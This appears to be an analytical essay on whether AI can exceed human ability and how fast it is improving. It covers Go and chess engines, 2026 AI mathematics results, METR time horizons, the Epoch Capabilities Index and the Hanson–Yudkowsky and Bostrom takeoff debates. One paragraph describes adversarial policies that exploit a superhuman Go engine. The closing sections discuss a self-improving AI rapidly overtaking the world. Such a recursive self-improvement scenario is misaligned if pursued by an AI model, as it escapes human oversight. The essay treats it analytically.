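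Supposed limits can also turn out to be wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies. It needs slightly fewer than the *n* log *n* steps of the standard method from 1965. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, doesn't expect anyone to use that first version soon, and knows of no direct practical use for any of the results OpenAI released with it. He does expect useful applications once mathematicians have understood the new ideas. That is still only an expectation, so it is clearer within mathematics than outside it whether more intelligence would achieve much.

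None of these limits is at the human level. They apply to people too, and people had not reached any of them in the fields where machines have since done better. But the limits make it likely that a machine's lead would be very uneven, large in mathematics and smaller wherever each answer requires a long experiment.

### The human-data ceiling

Language models learn mostly from human writing, so one might expect them to level off at about the ability of the best writers. El Louadi (2025) makes a broader version of this argument in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. People choose the goals and data used to train a model, and he notes that people also conceived every major advance in model design between 2023 and 2025. He concludes that what looks like a machine improving is ordinary optimisation directed by people.

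However, predicting human text is harder than writing it. A scientific article describes an experiment and then reports the result, which its authors may not have foreseen. A model that could predict the result from the description would be a better scientist than they were, and training rewards every improvement in such predictions. A model may never become that good, but the task itself doesn't limit it to the authors' level.

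Combining many people's judgments can also remove their individual mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained a model only on games by players rated up to 1,000, and it played at about 1,500 when they made it choose its most probable moves. Different beginners blunder in different ways, so the most common move in a position is often better than any one beginner's move. But a model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them in the same way, and averaging can't supply an idea that nobody in the data had.

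A model may also have read more than any person could. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Nature that AI systems already had a superhuman knowledge of existing mathematics, and that he was puzzled they weren't making big discoveries. Soon afterwards, an AI model produced what was, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), the first historically significant proof from AI. It solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem before. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

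Roman Sauer found something similar in OpenAI's October release. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he reports that two of the AI's "deeply creative" solutions use his favourite technique, which replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from a different field, on problems that "could not be farther apart". A person invented the technique, so the training data mattered a great deal, but the model found uses for it that its inventor had not found.

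El Louadi's point about human-chosen goals doesn't imply a ceiling either. People chose the rules of Go and made winning the goal, but Go programs still surpassed the human level.

### How far chess and Go engines went

Games are a convenient test because players have ratings. In the Elo system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and 400 points gives 91%.

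The highest chess rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The best engines are rated above 3,600, though on separate lists whose scale doesn't exactly match the human one. If the scales did match, Carlsen at his best would score fewer than two points in a hundred games against one of them. The best machine and the best human were almost level in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue narrowly beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, and engines have kept improving since.

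In Go, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues published ratings for successive versions of DeepMind's program in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017).

| Version | What it learned from | Rating | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games, then games against itself | 3,739 | Beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then games against itself | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
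| AlphaGo Zero | Games against itself only | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

AlphaGo Zero is direct evidence about the human-data ceiling. It started with random moves, learned from which side won, and became stronger than the versions that had learned from human games. AlphaGo Lee, which beat one of the best human players alive, was far below the best play possible. AlphaGo Master was rated 1,119 points higher, and by the Elo formula AlphaGo Lee would win about one game in 600 against it.

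How much room there is above the human level depends on the game. A child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no intelligence can do better. Top chess engines now draw so many games against each other from the normal starting position that organisers make them start from unbalanced ones. Perfect chess is probably a draw, so extra strength makes less and less difference to the results.

A superhuman system can also have strange weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to exploit KataGo, a leading Go engine. It won more than 97% of its games by tricking KataGo into misjudging groups of stones that form a ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 games out of 15. A rating is based on results against ordinary opponents, so it may not reflect weaknesses they don't look for.

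Games are a narrow test, though. AlphaGo can only play Go, and each game has fixed rules and a definite winner. Research mathematics is a much broader test.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Litt (2026) recalled in *A beginning for mathematics* that three years earlier, AI systems could not reliably add two numbers. By the summer of 2025, they had matched a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and by September 2026, he wrote, they were resolving major open questions on their own. In an earlier interview with Epoch AI, he had called the Olympiad a good baseline for the hardest problems AI could solve.

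A month later, OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 major open problems, and that it made progress on 372. It fully solved 63% of these, or about 234 (6% of the problems posed), and settled special cases of another 27%. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues call normal for frontier mathematics. They put the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. The model failed on most of the problems, but no human mathematician solves major open problems at a rate of one in 17, or at such a low cost.

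The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, was settled on 20 November. It concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and a standard formula predicts that number with an error of only about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that, however far one counts, the error is never much more than the square root of the number one counts up to.

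Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude models. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, though no one could have read that much code in that time. Dozens of people compiled it. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Several independent programs then checked the logic, including two that have been proved unable to accept a false proof.

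*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge says that he chose the approach, combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and led the search to the right starting point. He says that from there Claude "far outpaced" him and suggested steps that astonished him. The proof therefore shows a machine outpacing an expert on the hardest part of the best-known problem in the field, though it doesn't show that Claude would have solved the problem alone.

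It also helps with a worry about cherry-picking. With thousands of open problems to choose from, AI could achieve famous results by solving whichever problems happened to be easy for machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign more often than any other problem.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) addresses the same worry more systematically. It ranks open problems by how often research papers mention them, then counts how many of the top 100 have been solved. Thirty-two were solved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four.

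An older baseline gives a similar result. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates from conjectures on Wikipedia that notable ones have a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, about 0.35 of every 100 problems would be resolved in six months, so 32 is roughly 90 times the historical pace. The lists differ, and AI Impacts warns of biases in its own, but no plausible correction would remove a factor that large. However, mentions in papers measure a problem's fame better than its depth, and the 32 include problems that people solved with heavy AI assistance as well as those that machines solved by themselves.

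The numbers don't support the suspicion that AI is mostly good at finding counterexamples, where a computer can try a vast number of cases until one breaks the rule. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues get almost the same share for the October release, 78 of 372. The two figures overlap because many of the AI results djbinder counted come from that release.

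### Ord's essay and Patel's answer

All these machines worked on questions that people had already asked. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, an August 2026 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this leaves out the deepest part of mathematics. Computers took over arithmetic and then the routine manipulation of formulas, and proof is next. Ord places choosing good questions and inventing new fields above proof, and he found very little evidence that AI could do either.

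Ord explains that choosing questions is difficult because the statements that would fit on one line of a journal outnumber the particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond, but simply worked through the list, would not reach the interesting ones before the stars burnt out. Mathematicians somehow find good questions without looking at most of the bad ones. New fields are rarer than good questions and matter more. People could have invented probability theory in antiquity, and someone could have explained curved or higher-dimensional space to Euclid in an afternoon, but nobody thought of these ideas for two thousand years.

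He also tries to measure how much of the work is done in posing a question. If a theorem takes 200 bits to write down, the matching yes-or-no question already contains 199 of them, and the answer adds only one. The arithmetic is right, but bits are a poor measure of difficulty, since Riemann's question fits on one line and took 167 years to answer.

Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast about AI, replies to Ord in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask deep questions or open new fields. The problem was Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and solving it took 88 hours. If machines can do that much without the abilities Ord describes, their lack of those abilities is less reassuring than it sounds.

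Patel also thinks those abilities matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, and they value a conjecture largely for the theory it leads to. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston as saying that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. An AI company mostly wants a method that trains better models, whether or not anyone can explain why it works. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its main ingredient was in use before 2017, and a researcher he knows believes someone could have put the transformer together two years earlier.

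Ord and Patel disagree less than it appears. Ord describes what machines have not yet shown, and allows that they may show it very soon. Patel describes how much they can do in the meantime, which is part of why he expects rapid progress in AI research. He concedes too much when he grants that progress has favoured things like counterexamples, because the later count did not find that pattern. His comparison with AI research is also weaker than his reply to Ord. A computer can check a finished proof with little computing power, while testing whether a training method works at full scale can occupy a great many chips for weeks. Choosing which methods to test at that scale also requires asking good questions.

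Some evidence since August also goes beyond Ord's account of proof. In a footnote, he lists finding powerful new methods among the other important kinds of mathematical work, and Alpöge credits Claude with ideas of that sort. Nobody has yet identified a new field that a machine started.

Whether machines set the agenda in mathematics may not be a fair test of their ability for much longer. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) wants mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to their subject instead of asking what will happen to it. If people reserve the choice of questions for themselves, machines will keep working on human questions however capable they are.

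### From checkable answers to general intelligence

The mathematical results are better evidence about general intelligence than Go was, because Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers letters, and research mathematics draws on reading, planning and noticing distant connections. So a machine can surpass the best people in a broad intellectual field, at least at solving problems that researchers in the field have already posed. This is evidence against the view that human ability is a natural ceiling.

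But a reliable check makes a huge difference, and most fields lack one. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of a thousand. With a checker, 5,000 attempts give a 99.3% chance of at least one correct proof, and the checker identifies it. Without a checker, about five of those attempts would still be right, but there would be no way to tell which. The check also helps with reinforcement learning. A diplomat, by contrast, gets one attempt at a negotiation, and afterwards nobody can say for certain whether a different offer would have worked better.

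An AI could therefore be superhuman at mathematics and have only ordinary judgment about people, policy or which research is worth doing. Its judgment could also be superhuman, since skills learned on checkable problems may carry over to others. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything that one can definitely test. That includes a good deal of engineering and some AI research, but excludes much of what a superintelligence would have to do well. Those excluded abilities are hard to score. Ord notes that there is no good benchmark for asking the right questions, and the natural test, whether mathematicians are still working on a model's questions decades later, is far too slow for judging the models of 2026.

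## Measuring how fast AI is improving

Machines have surpassed the best people at Go and at solving open problems in mathematics, but a list of achievements doesn't show how fast AI is improving. Measuring that requires a scale that works for both weak and strong models, and an ordinary test covers only a small part of that range. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. Scores rose from 43.9% to a ceiling near 93%, where faulty questions block further gains and the exam could no longer distinguish a good model from a much better one.

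### How METR measures a time horizon

The evaluation organisation METR gets around this problem by measuring tasks in human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method, which has five steps:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths that a computer can score. The first set had 170. Of these, 66 take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as choosing the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems of eight hours each.
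2. Have skilled people attempt the tasks, and average the times of those who succeed. METR used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours.
3. Run the model on every task, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
4. Fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve that gives the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

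The curve is *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In March 2025 one of the best models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues also estimated the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. These were roughly a fifth as long, which makes β about 0.86. With a 50-minute horizon, the curve gives a success rate of 80% at 10 minutes, 50% at 50 minutes and 20% at a little over four hours.

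On a logarithmic scale, every doubling is an equal step, whether from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption by fitting a more flexible curve to data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Versions of GPT-4 from 2023 had horizons of under 4 minutes, so some of the growth in the next two years probably came from crossing this easier range, which 2026 models are well beyond.

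### The record since 2019

Kwa and colleagues measured 13 models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. Later measurements give shorter doubling times.

| Measurement | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kwa and colleagues, 2019–2025 | 170 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 revision, models since 2023 | 228 | 131 days | 7 times |
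| January 2026 revision, models since 2024 | 228 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | new, harder tasks | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The middle rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and corrected others. These changes lowered the estimate for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214, so GPT-5's horizon went from 16 times as long as GPT-4's to 59 times. Partly because of the task changes, METR's doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. When METR joined the new estimates to its old ones for the earliest models, the doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days.

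In their November report, Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. A rise from 50 minutes to 27 hours is about 32-fold, or five doublings in 20 months. That is one doubling every four months, close to METR's figure of 3.6 months.

Other pairs of points give a different answer. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Going from 12 hours to 27 in about nine months implies a doubling time of nearly eight months. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR changed the tasks between the two measurements. If the true figure was 5.3 hours, the doubling time would be under four months. Two points are too few to measure the trend, and a slowdown or surge inferred from one new model is mostly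 noise.

The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for failed attempts, small samples and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. A consistent error as large as the differences between individual people could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the growth rate could be wrong too.

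### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A different yardstick, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses tests that other people have already built. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates it from the scores of many models on many benchmarks, most of which only some of the models have taken. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the original method. Each model has an ability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D*, and a slope α describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with ability:

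score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A small invented case shows how overlapping scores fix everything else.

| | Easy benchmark | Middle benchmark | Hard benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 90% | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | not tested | 73% | 27% |

Let α be 1 throughout and set the difficulty of the middle benchmark to 0. Model A scored 50% on it, so A's ability is 0, and model B scored 73%, so B's ability is 1. A's score of 90% on the easy benchmark means that benchmark has a difficulty of −2.2, and B's 27% on the hard one means it has a difficulty of 2. For the two missing scores, the formula predicts 12% for A on the hard benchmark and 96% for B on the easy one. Ho and colleagues did the same with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using a computer to search for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that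 best fit all the scores at once.

Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks and a statistical method that also reports uncertainty. The scale is a convention, and *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, on its medium setting, at 150.

On the scale Ho and colleagues used, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the top score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The test for such changes is not very reliable. When Ho and colleagues ran theirs on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected acceleration 38% of the time. METR's horizons also sped up during 2024, which makes a false alarm less likely, though both series include many of the same models.

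The ECI rises in roughly a straight line while time horizons grow exponentially, and both can be true of the same models. Ho and colleagues found that each unit on their scale multiplies the time horizon by about 40, so a steady gain of 0.55 units a year makes the horizon 7.6 times as long every year. *General capability and capabilities generally* compares the ECI to IQ, where the size of a step depends on the assumptions used to build the scale. No measurement can settle whether ability "itself" grows exponentially, so a claim of exponential progress needs a unit, such as hours of human work, before anyone can check it.

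### How much less compute each year

Algorithmic efficiency separates better methods from bigger training runs, which neither scale does. Ho and colleagues estimated it using the equation *C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*, where *C* is a model's ability, *F* is its training compute, *k* is how much ability rises with more compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods.

They first estimated *k* from families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes, so that only the compute varied. The average was 0.168. They then used *k* to calculate *b* for every model, and found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

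The answer depends heavily on *k*, and they had only three families to estimate it from, all made by Meta.

| Family | *k* | Yearly gain in efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times |

Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. Across all three families, their estimates ranged from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50 per year. A factor of 1 would mean no progress, so the central figure of 6 is much less certain than it looks when a forecaster puts it into a formula.

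Forecasters also use rates of about 3, 3.5 and 10 times a year. Some of the disagreement comes from how the estimates define ability. An earlier study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) measured how well models predict text and got a figure close to 3. Cunningham's figure of 2.5 a year for GPT-2 is also based on text prediction.

Text prediction misses most of the effect of reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains this using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning starts. Large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised ECI scores but hardly changed the loss. Estimates of progress based on text prediction will therefore tend to be lower than those based on benchmarks.

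The estimate also depends on which models are followed. Ho and colleagues got a factor of about 9 a year when they followed the models with the best methods for their size, and 6 when they followed the most capable models. They also assumed that a new method helps small and large models equally, which may not be true.

### Kaplan on algorithms and compute

Outsiders have to guess how much compute most leading models used, but Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, knows the figures for his own company's models. He writes that capabilities have grown in recent years mainly because of algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Running at full speed, 10,000 H100 chips could do 10²⁶ operations in about four months.

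The figures from Ho and colleagues support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Ability rose by 0.55 units a year in total, and better methods alone would have raised it by about 0.3, so a little over half of the gain came from algorithms. Kaplan also says that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high, which may explain part of the difference. If outsiders get last year's compute right but put this year's at three times the true figure, they will attribute to extra compute some of the progress that came from better methods. If efficiency really rose eighteenfold, for example, they will report a sixfold gain. If they overestimate compute by the same factor every year, the error cancels out.

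Chips are still important. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find and test better methods as well as to train the final model. If the supply of chips stopped growing, the discovery of new methods would probably slow down too. His account also covers only one company.

### Extending the trend from 27 hours

The time a trend takes to reach a target is the number of doublings needed multiplied by the doubling time. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target to the present value. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 times the present value of 27 hours, or 2.6 doublings away. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 74 times the present value, or 6.2 doublings away.

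| Horizon | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One working month | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| One working year | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected AI to reach the one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. At the recent rate, AI would reach it more than a year before late 2028.

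An error in the starting point has a limited effect. If 27 hours is too high by a factor of 2.3, every date in the middle column should be about four months later. An error in the doubling time matters more the further ahead the projection goes, and it changes the date for the working year by 21 months.

The rate may also change. A chip shortage could slow it, or AI could raise it by speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the second possibility from inside the company. The table is a fair projection for the kind of task METR measures if nothing changes.

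### Long tasks run out

METR's scale gets less precise as models improve, because few tasks are long enough to challenge them. Its January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. When a model can do most of the longest tasks, the task length at which the curve predicts 50% success lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on a few failures.

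Benchmarks in the ECI also become less precise when a model gets nearly everything right. Using a simplified version of the index, *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates a model's index score to within 0.75 points from a benchmark that still challenges it, but only to within 4 points if the model gets 95% on that benchmark.

Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the tasks could become too easy to measure the latest models before METR has finished timing people on them.

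### Test tasks and ordinary work

A 27-hour horizon also means that the model fails half of all 27-hour tasks. A project of ten such tasks, each depending on the one before, would succeed once in 1,024 attempts if nobody caught the mistakes. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, as it was in 2025, the model can do tasks of only about five and a half hours with 80% reliability.

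The tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and a definite goal, because a computer has to score them. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on both the messier and the tidier tasks. This is reassuring about the trend, although a computer could score even the messier half.

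Other kinds of work have far shorter horizons. METR (2026) estimates that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Even if they grow just as fast, they are 19 to 24 months behind at the current rate. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes.

The sharpest criticism relies on figures from inside the laboratories. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark trends with the work that OpenAI and Google give their own agents. Naam extrapolates from ECI scores to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate and 177 times Google's, which would put the real horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than predicted in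 the charts.

Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's November measurement was about 27 hours at 50% reliability, so its 80% horizon is probably nearer to five and a half hours. That shrinks the gap with OpenAI from 133-fold to about 27-fold. Some real requests may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it may manage only on very short tasks.

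The two kinds of evidence are much closer at 50% reliability. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, which suggests a horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's.

Much of that difference may come from whose working time was measured. On a small set of METR's own code fixes, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor 27 hours could therefore take someone who knows the project about 1.5 to 5.5 hours. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect the speed of its own staff, the two results roughly agree.

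Naam is right that nobody should read 27 hours as "more than three days of an experienced employee's work". The charge that the charts are wrong goes too far, since models have improved very quickly on tasks of that kind by every measure. The slow growth inside OpenAI is the more serious finding. It covers only a few months, but if it continues, models' performance on real work will fall further behind their performance on tests each month. Averages also hide large differences between tasks. The same agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

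### Training for the test

Developers know which benchmarks people watch, and they can train models on similar problems. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent speed-up in three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics. Laboratories have worked hard on both subjects, and a computer can check the answers. A fourth measure, in which models solve unusual machine-learning problems without outside tools, showed no speed-up, though it has only about a year of data from before the speed-up seen in the others. Faster progress on tests since 2024 may therefore overstate how much AI progress has sped up elsewhere.

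Combining benchmarks helps only if developers neglect some of them. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark than their overall ability predicted, and lower on one that uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. A laboratory can raise its ECI score by improving only its models' coding, because the index combines all of these abilities into a single number.

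### Revenue as a cross-check

Training a model for a test raises its score more easily than it raises revenue. Customers have messy problems of their own, and many will stop paying for a model that only does well on benchmarks. If the length of tasks AI could complete grew tenfold a year while customers' spending on AI stayed flat, there would be reason to doubt the tests.

But revenue measures ability only loosely. It can grow because of better advertising or because companies are adopting models that have been available for a year. It can also fall while AI does more work. If the price of a job drops by 90% and customers order eight times as many, the seller's revenue falls by 20%.

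Spending inside the laboratories has similar weaknesses. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. The laboratories evidently value the results, but they are paying for their own products, and the heaviest users are not typical. Revenue is more useful for catching a large error in the other measures than for estimating a doubling time.

### Beyond the longest human task

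Nobody knows what time horizon, if any, would amount to superintelligence. METR compares models with skilled professionals, and Kwa and colleagues expected that people with a few years' experience could do most of the tasks. A model with a one-year horizon could do a lot of useful engineering and still have no better ideas than an ordinary engineer. Even a very long horizon measured this way would not be enough to meet Bostrom's definition, which requires a large lead over the best people in nearly every field.

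To use a task, METR also needs a person to have finished it, or at least a credible estimate of how long a person would take. Kwa and colleagues included only tasks that a person had completed. The method therefore can't assign a completion time to a problem that nobody has solved.

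## Comparing the arguments for an abrupt and for a gradual rise

Time horizons and index scores show how fast AI has improved so far, but not whether the trend will continue to superintelligence or whether one system will at some point leap far above the trend. The debate about these two questions is older than the measurements, and it is mostly about what kind of thing intelligence is and which earlier technologies it resembles.

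### The 2008 debate

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about whether the rise would be abrupt or gradual in a long series of blog posts, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

Yudkowsky pointed out that, until now, whatever makes the improvements has itself barely changed. Evolution made better brains without being redesigned by them, and people have built better and better technology with the same brains as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own program would change the improver as well. He argued that such a loop should either stall or accelerate rapidly, since a smooth rise would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. He also expected the gains to stay within one system, because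 AIs with different designs would store what they had learned in incompatible forms and could not easily trade improvements. A system that began to improve itself might overtake the rest of the world in weeks, though he wrote that a rise lasting two years would still support his argument.

Economic growth had sped up enormously about three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and Hanson expected the next speed-up to follow the same pattern. The pioneers of farming and industry did not take over the world, because their knowledge spread to everyone else. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents to a thousand professionals. The team never got far ahead of others, and it then lost most of its funding and broke up. Hanson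 concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and that many firms trading improvements would speed up the whole economy together.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both made predictions that look poor in 2026. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right mathematical design could produce human-level intelligence, but that is roughly how today's models got as far as they have. Yudkowsky thought neural networks were the wrong approach. He also thought programmers with only partial understanding were unlikely to push an AI smoothly up to average human ability, and wrote that their success would count somewhat against him. AI companies have since made a good deal of progress that way.

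Hanson's predictions about trade between AI developers have held up better. He predicted that competing designs would converge on a standard, and nearly all leading language models now use the transformer, so a method that works for one company often works for its rivals. But this evidence comes only from the years before AI could do much AI research, and both men expected those years to be calmer.

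### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's 2014 book expressed the question as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, whether it comes from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further step takes. Suppose people supply 100 units of effort a month and each point of intelligence takes 50 units, so the system gains 2 points a month. If the system starts supplying another 900 units a month itself, it gains 20 points a month. If each point also starts to take 500 units, the gain falls back to 2. If each point takes only 5 units instead, the gain rises to 200.

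Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. He thought the effort going into improving the system would surge once the system did most of that work itself. He also thought recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, might be low near the human level, for example if powerful enough computers already existed and only the right software was missing. He therefore considered a slow takeoff unlikely.

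The fraction is nearly true by definition, so we can't use it to predict the type of takeoff until someone measures both effort and difficulty. It does imply that a high ratio only makes progress fast, while a jump requires a sudden surge in effort or a collapse in difficulty. Each of the main arguments for a jump gives a reason to expect one or the other.

### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for a gradual rise in a 2018 essay and proposed a test based on world output. He calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than current growth. Alexander (2022) notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that world output now doubles about every 25 years, whereas a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year.

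| Year | Output on a gradual path | Output on an abrupt path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 105 | 103 |
| 2 | 116 | 106 |
| 3 | 139 | 109 |
| 4 | 173 | 113 |
| 5 | 234 | 116 |
| 6 | 351 | 119 |
| 7 | 702 | 239 |

On the gradual path, output more than doubles between years 1 and 5, two years before it doubles within a single year. On the abrupt path, nothing unusual happens until year 7.

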